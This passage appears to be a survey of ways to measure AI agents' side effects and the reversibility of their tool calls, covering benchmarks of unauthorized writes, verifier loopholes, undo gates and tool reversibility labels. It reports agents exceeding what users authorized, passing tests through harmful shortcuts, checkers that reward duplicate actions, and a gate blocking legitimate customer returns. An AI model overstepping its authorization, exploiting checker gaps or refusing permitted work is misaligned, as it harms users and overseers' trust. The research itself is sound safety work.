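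The gap is large partly because Cong and colleagues kept only cases where the reconstructed state reveals the violation and no single action does. It is more informative to compare guardrails, which are programs that block unsafe actions. One rule-based guardrail read all the earlier steps without reconstructing the state, and it still missed 92% of these violations. GuardAgent, a stronger system that reasons about the run, missed 39%. So access to the history is not enough, and software also has to use it to work out the current state.

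The description that worked was also short, with a handful of variables chosen because company policy refers to them. It left out everything like the audit entry. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to compute a penalty, but it depends on having a policy that specifies what matters, and RR was meant to work without one.

### Comparing recorded changes with authorized ones

The most developed substitute for a full state description records only what the agent changed and compares it with what the user allowed. SABENCH, the benchmark of 201 office tasks introduced in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, defines an agent's unauthorized changes as

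set(W) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

W is the sequence of successful writes, meaning tool calls that changed something. A_explicit is the set of writes the user authorized, and the backslash removes authorized writes from W. A_implicit covers bookkeeping, and its only rule is that the agent may mark a message as read if it also does something else with that message, such as replying. The program describes each write by its tool, action, the object and fields it changed, and whether it reached anyone outside the workspace.

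The comparison ranks the actions on the folder in the order the user wanted. Reading a file is not a write, so it counts as 0, and the audit entry is not counted. Deleting the log is a write the user authorized, so it also counts as 0. Wiping the folder also deletes the configuration file, which the user did not authorize, so it counts as 1. The calculation needs neither reachability nor a no-op, because the list of authorized writes replaces the baseline.

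The program checks whether the agent completed the task by starting from the recorded initial state, applying the agent's successful writes in order, and testing the result against the task's goal conditions. The same record of tool calls always gives the same verdict. The check uses neither the agent's own account of what it did nor a language model as a judge.

The tasks vary in how the target is connected to other things and in the kind of mistake an agent could easily make. The target may stand alone, belong to a series of meetings or an email thread, involve outside recipients, or have related items in another tool. The mistake may be guessing at an ambiguous request, choosing the wrong target, setting off further changes, or doing more than the user asked.

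Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely between tasks. It was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks, although every model had instructions to ask a question instead of guessing. The rate was also higher for targets connected to other items. It was 22.1% for targets within a series or thread and 21.0% for targets with related items in another tool, compared with 9.4% for targets that stood alone.

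The models all date from early 2026, but their side-effect rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The share of goals met varied much less, so a ranking by task success would not have shown most of the difference in side effects.

A smaller study, using 115 of the tasks and three models, tested whether added instructions reduce unauthorized changes. One instruction, the confirmation rule, required the model to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the workspace or to a target the user had not named. Another, the preview rule, required it to list all its intended writes before making any.

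| Model | Measure | No added rule | Confirmation | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Unauthorized changes | 18.3% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| | Goal met | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Unauthorized changes | 25.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% |
| | Goal met | 93.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Unauthorized changes | 24.3% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| | Goal met | 97.4% | 84.3% | 95.7% |

The confirmation rule cut unauthorized changes by about half to nearly three quarters. It also lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points, but this understates the loss because the goal automatically counts as met on the 45 ambiguous tasks. On the other 70, the share fell by 21 to 27 points. The preview rule lowered the share of goals met by less, but its effect on unauthorized changes was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

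### What the comparison leaves out

Somebody has to write the list of authorized changes for each task. The benchmark's lists come from 47 templates, each producing four or five similar tasks, but a user who types a request to an agent provides no such list. People also disagree about what a request covers. Three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority matched the benchmark's verdict on 72 of the other 78.

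The result also depends on how strict the list is. If permission to change an object covers any further change to it, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3%. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, it falls to 7.6%. The differences between models and between kinds of task mostly remain, so the comparison is more reliable for ranking agents than for estimating how often they overstep.

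The count also does not measure consequences. Deleting the configuration file adds one unauthorized write whether or not a backup exists. An authorized change adds nothing even if it does great damage, as it would if the program in the folder turned out to need the log that the user asked the agent to delete. The label for changes visible outside the workspace separates an email to the wrong customer from an internal note, but it describes only who can see a change, not how much harm it does.

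The formula also does not count duplicate writes, because W becomes a set before the comparison, and a set holds each element only once. If the user authorized one reply and the agent sends it twice, both writes have the same description and match the same entry on the list, so the second email does not count as an unauthorized change.

### Programs that check the final state

Other benchmarks compare the final state with what it should be, and they differ in how much of that state they examine. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for one particular harm in each task. Its tasks are based on shell-scripting tasks that already had a test for correctness. A language model made small changes to the instructions and wrote a test for an unintended harm that the new wording might provoke. In one example, the user wants one file appended to another, and the script must not add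 the same content again if it is run twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file.

On 150 such tasks, four leading models passed the correctness test in 95.1% of cases, but completed only 37.0% without triggering the harm. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7% without triggering it. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which a weaker model had already caused the harm. Human reviewers also found that 4 of 25 sampled tasks were invalid, for instance because the user might reasonably have expected the harm. Still, stronger models repeated many of the weaker models' mistakes, and the correctness tests did not detect them.

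A test for one harm needs no list of authorized changes, but it misses every other harm. It also misses anything the agent reverses before the end. If a script makes a private file readable by everyone and later restores the permissions, the final state shows no problem, even though somebody could have copied the file in between.

Benchmarks that try to check for unrequested changes in general also have gaps. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined the programs that decide whether an agent passed. A correct run requires that the requested change happened and that everything else stayed as it was. Computer scientists call the second requirement the frame condition, and an impact measure quantifies how badly an agent violates it.

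Abrich took correct runs and edited them to introduce errors. When the edit left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, the checkers caught every run that ended in an incorrect state. They were much less reliable at catching additions. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to colleagues who owe money for a dinner. The checker confirms which tables changed and that no existing request was edited or deleted, but it doesn't count the new requests, so an agent that bills a colleague twice passes. Duplicates passed in all six tasks built from this template and another about a music queue. With one added line per template requiring the right number of new records, the checkers rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs.

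WorkArena tests agents on forms in ServiceNow, a platform for business software. When its checker ran once, after the agent submitted the form, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in a field it hadn't been asked to fill in. It missed these additions because it relied on a marker that the web page set when such a field changed, and submitting the form loaded a new page without the marker. Checking after every field caught most of the additions, but missed all eight cases where the last field filled in was a text field or a link to another record.

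These gaps matter for training too, because developers use such checkers to compute rewards. Abrich identifies three published training methods that would give a run with the duplicate payment request the same full reward as a correct run. Nobody has shown that training makes duplicates more common. In older test runs by AppWorld's developers, agents created a payment request in 249 runs and repeated it in 29 of them. All 29 failed, at least 20 of them for reasons other than the duplicate.

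Abrich suggests replacing individual tests with a single comparison of the whole final state against the expected one. This raises the same problem as the audit entry. Timestamps differ between any two runs and some tasks have several acceptable results, so someone has to tell the program which differences to ignore. In Abrich's own experiment, 27 of 84 planned pairs of WorkArena runs were unusable because the benchmark gave each task's hardware record a new serial number, so the two runs no longer matched.

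All of these checkers work on simulated apps, test installations or isolated machines, where a program can read every relevant record. In real use, part of the state is on other people's computers. In SABENCH, 170 of the 421 unauthorized writes reached someone outside the workspace. The benchmark records that an email was sent, but the effects of a real email depend on whether the recipient reads it, forwards it or acts on it, which the sender's software usually cannot detect.

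## Judging whether a tool call can be undone

RR needs the reachability of every pair of states, which was already impractical for a folder of 50 files, and a company's mailboxes and databases are far larger. Researchers who work on tool-using agents therefore mostly ask whether the agent can return to the state before each call, which requires checking only one pair of states.

### Learned reversibility

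The question is older than language-model agents. When a robot learns by trial and error, someone normally has to return it to the start after each attempt. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one for the task and one for returning to the start. Before each step toward the task, the program checks the return policy's Q-value for that step. If a successful return earns 1 point and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability that the agent could still get back. If the value is below a threshold, the program cancels the step and the return policy takes over.

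In a simulated task where the agent could permanently push a puck out of its work area, this method used half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually reached the same reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without adding steps to the solution.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, gave the idea a formal definition. The degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s is

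φ(s, a) = max over all policies of P(the agent returns to s after taking a)

This is the undiscounted reachability of the previous state, so 1 − φ is the unreachability measure with that state as the baseline.

One method uses the order of observations to estimate whether an action can be undone. A classifier receives two observations from the same run and predicts which came first. If the agent can move back and forth between two situations, both orders occur and the classifier can only guess. If intact grass always comes before trampled grass, the classifier becomes confident, and the program treats the step between them as irreversible. In a test world where stepping on grass spoils it, an agent blocked from taking steps judged irreversible learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass during training. However, the classifier had already learned from runs in which an agent moved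 at random, and those runs had to include spoiled grass.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only observations within a fixed time window, which hides reversals that take many steps, and for applying one threshold everywhere. Grinsztajn and colleagues show one such long reversal, a push in the puzzle game Sokoban that takes at least 17 moves to undo. On a computer, permanent traces like the audit entry would also be a problem, because a classifier could use timestamps and growing counters to put any two observations in order, and every call would then look irreversible.

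*GUI-Reflection* (2025) trains models that operate phone screens to name the action that would undo a given action. Each of the 8,642 training examples shows the model screenshots from before and after the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference answers, so the models are trained to match another model's judgment.

The two reinforcement learning methods depend on practice, and an agent can't practice on a customer's only copy of a file. The more recent methods for tool calls mostly rely on people to write down which actions can be reversed and how.

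### Restoration and compensation

Whether a tool call can be undone depends on what counts as undoing it. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. An idempotent action, in their usage, leaves the world unchanged, like reading a file. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when the agent creates a file that it can then delete. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, as when the agent books a ticket that it can cancel for a fee. An irreversible action can be neither reversed nor compensated for, as when the agent deletes the only copy of some data.

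Once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, it cannot avoid the overhead of compensating for it, however well it plans afterward. Zhai and colleagues conclude that this overhead comes from the tools, not the algorithm. A developer can reduce it by adding a cancellation function to a booking tool, but not by using a better model.

RR does not treat compensation as a separate category. After a refund, the bank's records show both a payment and a refund, so the exact earlier state never returns. If the state description includes those records, unreachability is 1 with or without the refund. If it includes only the balances, the refund fully restores the earlier state. A separate label for compensation avoids this all-or-nothing result, but someone has to judge which final states are acceptable.

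Compensation can also go wrong in ways that restoring a file from a copy usually doesn't. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent that pays an invoice and receives no confirmation. If the payment never went through and the agent requests a refund without checking, the refund itself is an error. In another case, the agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't undo what the supplier did. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, similarly class sending an email as destructive because its recipients have read it.

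### POLAR's search for an inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into a gate that checks each call before it runs. Someone familiar with the tools first uses five relations to describe how each tool can be reversed.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the call | w |
| Bounded reversibility | The tool can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
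| Compensation | Another tool makes up for the call at some cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something nobody can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The call reaches someone outside, for example by email | 0 |

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the writer's confidence in the entry. The loss, also below 1, represents the cost of compensation, such as a cancellation fee.

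When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the program goes through four steps:

1. It rebuilds a list of facts about the current state from the database and the calls the agent has already made. These facts do not come from the model's own account.
2. It searches for an undo sequence. If the agent has proposed several calls, the search starts with the last one and works backward, looking up which tools could reverse each call and whether their conditions hold.
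3. It gives the sequence the score of its weakest step, so one step that scores 0 brings the whole score to 0.
4. If it finds no complete sequence, or the best score is below 0.80, it blocks the call and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

An airline agent that cancels a booking can make it again, but the new booking gets a different reservation number, so the relation between the two calls is compensation. At a confidence of 0.95, a loss of 0.1 would give a score of 0.855, and the gate would let the cancellation go ahead. A loss of 0.2 would give a score of 0.76, and the gate would block it.

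The program neither runs the undo sequence nor simulates the state after the call, so Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis about recovery, not a proof. In the airline example, someone else might buy the seat before the agent can book it again.

### Results on customer-service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent uses tools to change flight bookings, shop orders or phone service while another language model plays the customer. They attempted 150 runs for each model and domain, with the gate and without it. The table gives the average task reward, on a scale of 0 to 1, first without the gate and then with it.

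| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

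On airline tasks, reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. Across all domains, it rose in only 8 of 18 cases. In retail, GPT-OSS 120B's reward fell by 0.24, more than half its original value.

Some of the gains are less certain than they look, because these averages leave out runs that ended in technical errors. When Kang and colleagues compared only runs that had finished both with and without the gate, Llama's airline gain fell from 0.18 to 0.14. Gemini's fell from 0.11 to 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

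The two models that lost reward on airline tasks had the highest scores there without the gate. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result gives little reason to expect a gain for today's leading models, which are much stronger than any of these.

The retail losses resemble the omelette example, in which a ban on irreversible changes also forbids the task. In retail, the gate most often blocked the tools that process returns and exchanges. With GPT-OSS 120B, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges. The relations mark both as external side effects, so they score 0, although the customer may have asked for them. Kang and colleagues consider these blocks a plausible explanation for the lost reward. They also built a version that asks the customer to confirm, which might avoid the problem, but they withhold its results because their surviving records conflict.

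It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse caused the airline gains. In one variant, the gate accepted only exact inverses. No airline tool has one, so this version blocked nearly every change the agent tried to make. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. The gains may therefore come simply from blocking a weak model's changes.

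Kang and colleagues say that reward does not measure how much harm the gate prevented. Nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so a prevented mistake and a refused harmless request look the same in the log. They also haven't shown that POLAR is better than a trivial program that blocks most changes.

The threshold has a large effect in the airline domain. Among logged airline decisions where the program had at least one candidate undo sequence, 37% had a sequence that scored 0.80 or more. At a threshold of 0.85 the share would be 18%, and at 0.50 it would be 100%. The designer has to choose the threshold, as with the weight λ in AUP.

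### Labels that tools declare

Tool developers can supply some of this information themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. Programs called servers offer the tools, and a host, the application in which the model runs, calls them. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, explains that a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

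- The read-only hint states whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged.
- The destructive hint states whether its changes may be destructive, as opposed to only adding something.
- The idempotent hint states whether a second identical call is safe.
- The open-world hint states whether the tool interacts with outside parties.

If a developer leaves the hints out, the defaults assume the worst, so an unlabeled tool counts as able to make destructive changes.

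Nothing enforces the hints, so a tool that a server declares read-only can still delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore warns that hosts should never base decisions about tool use on hints from servers they don't trust. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits and found that a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of them.

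Many tools also lack useful hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry. The destructive hint applies only to tools that change something. Of all the tools, 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied, and only 3.1% were declared destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, but excluding that publisher barely changes either figure. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools on randomly chosen servers had no hints at all.

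Even an accurate hint describes a tool, not a particular call. If an agent runs all shell commands through one tool, listing a folder and wiping it get the same label. A file-deletion tool has the same label whether or not a backup exists. The hints also can't express compensation, so a booking the agent can cancel for a small fee looks no different from one it can't cancel.

### Five reversibility classes

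Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a more detailed set of labels, called Reversibility Classes.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known action leads to an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
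| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure or loss that nobody can reverse or make up for | Never act without approval |

The class can depend on a call's arguments, which partly solves the problem of giving each tool a single label. A call with several effects receives the highest class among them, and an unknown call counts as R4. A deployment can lower an edit to R1 by saving a copy first, but the edit keeps its original class if the program can't confirm the copy.

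Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with help from AI. For 481 of these tools, they found hints they could compare with the labels. When they translated the hints into classes, the class differed from the label for 118 tools. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. The 118 include all 13 compensable tools in the comparison, because no combination of hints translates into R2, the compensable class. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask before acting.

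These differences don't show which label is right. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of his ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. He approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the match rate doesn't measure accuracy.

The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, and the review confirmed only one of them. It moved 15 to R2 and another 15 to R3 or R4. The R1 labels were the least stable, and they matter most because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change things without asking. Some of the disagreements came from assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it.

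### What happens when someone runs the undo

One way to test a claim that a call is restorable is to try restoring the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi did this with files, the version-control program Git and the database program SQLite. They ran a few hand-picked cases on local test data, so the results show how recovery can fail but not how often.

In the file tests, the program saved a copy of the file before the agent edited it. Restoring the copy fully undid the edit when nobody had changed the file since. When a colleague had added work to a different paragraph after the agent's edit, restoring the copy erased that work in all four test files.

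A three-way merge used the saved copy to separate the agent's edit from later ones, then removed only the agent's edit. This left the file as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, the baseline that impact measures usually use. If a later edit had changed the same line as the agent's, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Git stores successive versions of a project as commits. The usual command for undoing an agent's latest commit moves the project's history back by one commit. If a colleague has committed since, the command removes the colleague's commit and keeps the agent's. It also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge, because it did not restore the markers that recorded the merge as pending. The registry had labeled Git commits R1 without mentioning this exception.

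In SQLite, the agent created a table, and deleting the table reversed the change. If a colleague had added a row to the table in the meantime, the deletion destroyed that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the original and final states would show a full recovery.

A conditional undo avoided this kind of loss. To undo the agent's change to a value in a row, the program wrote the old value back only if the row had not changed since. If a colleague had edited the row, the undo left the colleague's value in place.

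Giving each action a single label can also hide differences between programs. In a related test, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved text field in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

### Comparison with relative reachability

An undo test has the same weakness as unreachability. If a table has ten rows and no backup, each lost row halves the number of states the agent can still reach, as with the files earlier.

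| Measure | Delete one row | Delete all ten rows |
|---|---|---|
| RR, undiscounted | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 1 | 1 |
| POLAR | Block | Block |
| Reversibility Class | R4 | R4 |
| MCP destructive hint | Yes | Yes |

Only RR reflects that the second deletion destroys more. If the user asked the agent to delete one outdated row, the undo tests give it no reason to choose that call over emptying the table. Unreachability failed the Box test for the same reason. Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes do not replace a judgment of severity. A program could roughly estimate severity by counting the affected rows before the call runs, but the count would treat a test entry and a customer's only record alike.

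Undo tests also usually rate calls one at a time. Suppose the configuration file has exactly one backup. Deleting either the file or the backup alone is reversible, because the agent can copy the one that remains. If a program checks both deletions before either has run, it may approve both, and together they destroy the file. Rechecking the current state after the first deletion would prevent this, but a fixed label for each tool would not.

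Small costs can accumulate in the same way. If one booking that the agent could cancel for a fee passes POLAR's threshold, a hundred such bookings all pass. The program also computes a total loss, but uses it only to choose between recovery sequences.

Waghmare and Sufi address one problem with sequences of calls. Once an agent has read data in a session, their program treats any later call that could send data outside as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier benchmark runs, including 29 in which an attacker had achieved a goal through a call that Waghmare and Sufi could identify. The rule would have required approval for all 29 calls, while a rule requiring approval for every write would have covered 18. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, their rule would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the write rule.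 It catches the 11 additional attacks only because it counts retrieving a web page as a way to send data out.

The result of an undo test also depends on who has the authority to restore the earlier state. If an agent deletes a file that only an administrator can recover, the call is restorable for the administrator but R3 for the agent. RR also depends on this because its maximum covers only policies that the agent could follow. Under both measures, more access makes an agent's actions look safer. An agent that can write to the backups can restore more files, so deleting those files is rated as less serious, but the same access may let the agent delete the backups.

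### The case for a coarse test

An undo test has practical advantages over RR. POLAR needs no training and doesn't change the agent's weights or prompt, whereas the grid-world version of RR took 10,000 practice episodes. Each refusal also has a specific reason, so an operator who notices that the gate is blocking ordinary returns can find the entry that marks them as an external side effect and decide whether to change it. RR averages over thousands of states, so it has no single entry to correct.

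A language model can judge each call without hand-written relations, but its verdict is harder to check. Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with their own adaptation of InferAct, which uses a model this way. POLAR scored higher for all six models on airline tasks and lower for five of the six on retail tasks. It made no additional model calls, while the InferAct version normally made two for each proposed change.

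People can also test and correct written labels. The Git experiment identified a specific mistake in one entry, and one correction would reach everyone who uses the registry. But someone has to write the entries for every new tool, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how much work that takes. An incomplete entry can be worse than none, because POLAR blocks a call when it finds no undo sequence. If a tool changes an order and also emails the customer, but its entry lists only that the agent can change the order back, the gate would approve the call and the email would go out.

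## Estimating what the agent could still achieve

An undo test checks whether the agent can return to one earlier state. AUP covers more, but it needs a Q-function for every auxiliary goal. In the grid worlds, a table could hold the Q-values, and in a larger game a neural network learned them. Language-model agents have only rougher estimates, and most of these are about the agent's own task rather than auxiliary goals.

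### Learned values in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it no points, and they are fragile, so a careless agent destroys many of them. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. The agent does not receive this score during training.

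Wainwright and Eckersley also tried the simplest possible impact measure, a state-difference penalty. It subtracts a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting state, so it needs neither values nor predictions. The penalty did much worse in levels with spawners, which create new cells at random. The agent lost points for those cells and could improve its score by destroying the spawner. A growing log file would cause the same problem, because an agent could reduce its penalty by stopping the program that writes the file.

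Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to this game. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent could not have learned Q-values for goals that assign each state a random number. They used a different kind of goal and trained the agent in four stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while a program recorded what it observed.
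2. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learned to compress each observation into a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward.
3. Another network practiced for a million steps to learn the Q-values for that reward.
4. The agent then trained on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty computed from the fixed Q-values. The weight λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

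The table compares the result with an agent trained without a penalty and with one trained under the state-difference penalty.

| Task | Side effects under AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | State-difference penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
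| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Fewer side effects, less reward |

On the task with spawners, the AUP agent also earned 11% more reward than the agent without a penalty. The state-difference penalty prevented more damage on two of the tasks without spawners. In those levels, almost nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so the penalty nearly measures the side-effect score directly. Files and databases on a working computer change all the time, so the spawner task is the more relevant comparison.

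Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that the best achievable values of different goals are so strongly correlated that damage affects the value of almost any one of them. They did not test this directly, and they could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. Goals based on a more detailed compression were harder to learn, so poorly estimated Q-values may be part of the reason.

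The agent's behavior again depended on the weight λ. It became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. The main experiments tested agents on the levels they had trained on. In a further test that used a new level for every run, AUP agents still caused fewer side effects than agents with no penalty.

The extra computation was modest, with each training run taking 8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 6. The practice is harder to reproduce for an agent that uses real tools. A million practice steps for a single goal take little computation in a simulated grid, but each step of a language-model agent requires a large model to generate text and a program to run a command. Turner and colleagues also note that nobody had yet tested AUP in a partially observable environment, and every language-model agent works in one.

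### Critics and process reward models

A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and these do not indicate how much reward the agent could still earn. Some training methods add a critic, a network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current position onward. GRPO, another common training method, has no critic and instead compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for several attempts at the same task.

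Accurate critics are difficult to train for these agents. According to *ProAct* (2026), language models collect experience too slowly for their critics to give stable estimates, whereas the small networks used in traditional reinforcement learning can quickly collect millions of steps. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) compares PPO, a training method that uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not. The comparison uses τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark on which Kang and colleagues tested POLAR. QwQ-32B solved 52% of retail tasks and 41% of airline tasks after training with PPO, compared with 49% and 39% after training with GRPO. The critic therefore improved results only slightly, although these figures do not measure how accurate its predictions were.

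Even a perfect critic of this kind would not be enough for AUP, because it predicts success at the task, while AUP needs estimates for other goals. Each auxiliary goal would need its own critic. A critic also predicts what the agent will achieve with its present skill, not what the best policy could achieve. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to restart the program in the folder, and the agent lacks the skill to do this even with the configuration file in place. Its expected success is zero both before and after it deletes the file, so AUP would not penalize the deletion.

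Process reward models judge individual steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this. People labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or harmful to the task, and two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of them. Twenty models labeled the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first harmful step, or that there was none, in 65.8% of runs.

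The strongest proprietary model and the strongest open model also both labeled too many steps as helpful, often mistaking neutral steps for helpful ones. A penalty based on such labels would therefore tend to be too small. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which compares 17 models on a similar test, finds that larger and more capable models judge steps better. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, training on 800 of the labeled runs raised a model's accuracy from 55.3% to 74.6%.

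However, such a label describes progress on the user's task. Deleting everything in the folder frees disk space, so a judge that considers only the user's request could label the step helpful. To approximate AUP, the judge would have to assess the same deletion against other goals, such as running the program as its owner set it up, and estimate how much harder each goal had become. Three labels are too coarse for that estimate.

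### Asking the model how likely it is to succeed

A designer could ask a model how likely an agent would be to achieve a goal after the proposed tool call, and how likely after doing nothing. This needs no training and works for any goal that someone can describe. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) measured how accurate such predictions are for an agent's main task. Three models, among the strongest at the start of 2026, each attempted 100 software tasks. Separate agents using the same models could read the code but not run it, and estimated the chance of success either before the attempt or after seeing the finished solution.

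The table shows how often each model succeeded and how often it predicted it would. The last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the attempt | Telling success from failure, before | Telling success from failure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
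| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Overconfidence alone would do little harm to an AUP penalty, because the formula subtracts one estimate from another and an error that raises both by 40 points cancels out. Low scores in the last two columns matter more, because a model that can barely tell successes from failures is unlikely to lower its estimate when a goal has become harder. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%. If its estimates were equally high after both branches, the penalty would be close to zero for every tool call, including the one that wipes the folder.

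Watching the agent at work did not help much either. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident as a run went on, but by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. Instructing the model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered all estimates about equally, so it would not make the difference between two estimates more accurate. The other two models' estimates fell more on failures, but with 100 tasks this could be chance.

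Newer models remain overconfident, though some are much less so. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks before they began. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

Training can also make the predictions more useful, but perhaps not in the way AUP requires. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents rewarded for matching their stated confidence to the eventual outcome. They learned to recognize earlier which tasks they would fail, but mostly not which attempts at the same task would fail. An AUP penalty compares how well the agent could achieve the same goal from two slightly different situations, which is closer to telling two attempts apart than to telling an easy task from a hard one.

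Kaddour and colleagues paid an average of $0.23 for a standard review of a finished solution. If each prediction cost the same, the ten needed for five auxiliary goals and two branches would add $2.30 to every tool call.

### What direct measurement would cost

A program could measure the agent's success instead of predicting it. It would start from two copies of the environment, one after the tool call and one after doing nothing, let the agent attempt each auxiliary goal several times in each copy, and count the successes. With five goals and eight attempts per goal in each copy, a single tool call would require 80 attempts. The software tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' study took up to 15 minutes each, so 80 similar attempts could take up to 20 hours of agent time. A session with 100 tool calls would require 8,000 attempts.

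Eight attempts also give a very imprecise answer. If the true success rate is p and each branch has n attempts, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√(2 · p · (1 − p) / n)

With eight attempts per branch and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two branches is 25 percentage points. A tool call that lowered the true rate from 60% to 40% would often appear to have left it unchanged or raised it. With 100 attempts per branch, the standard error falls to 7 points, but testing five goals on both branches then takes 1,000 attempts per tool call.

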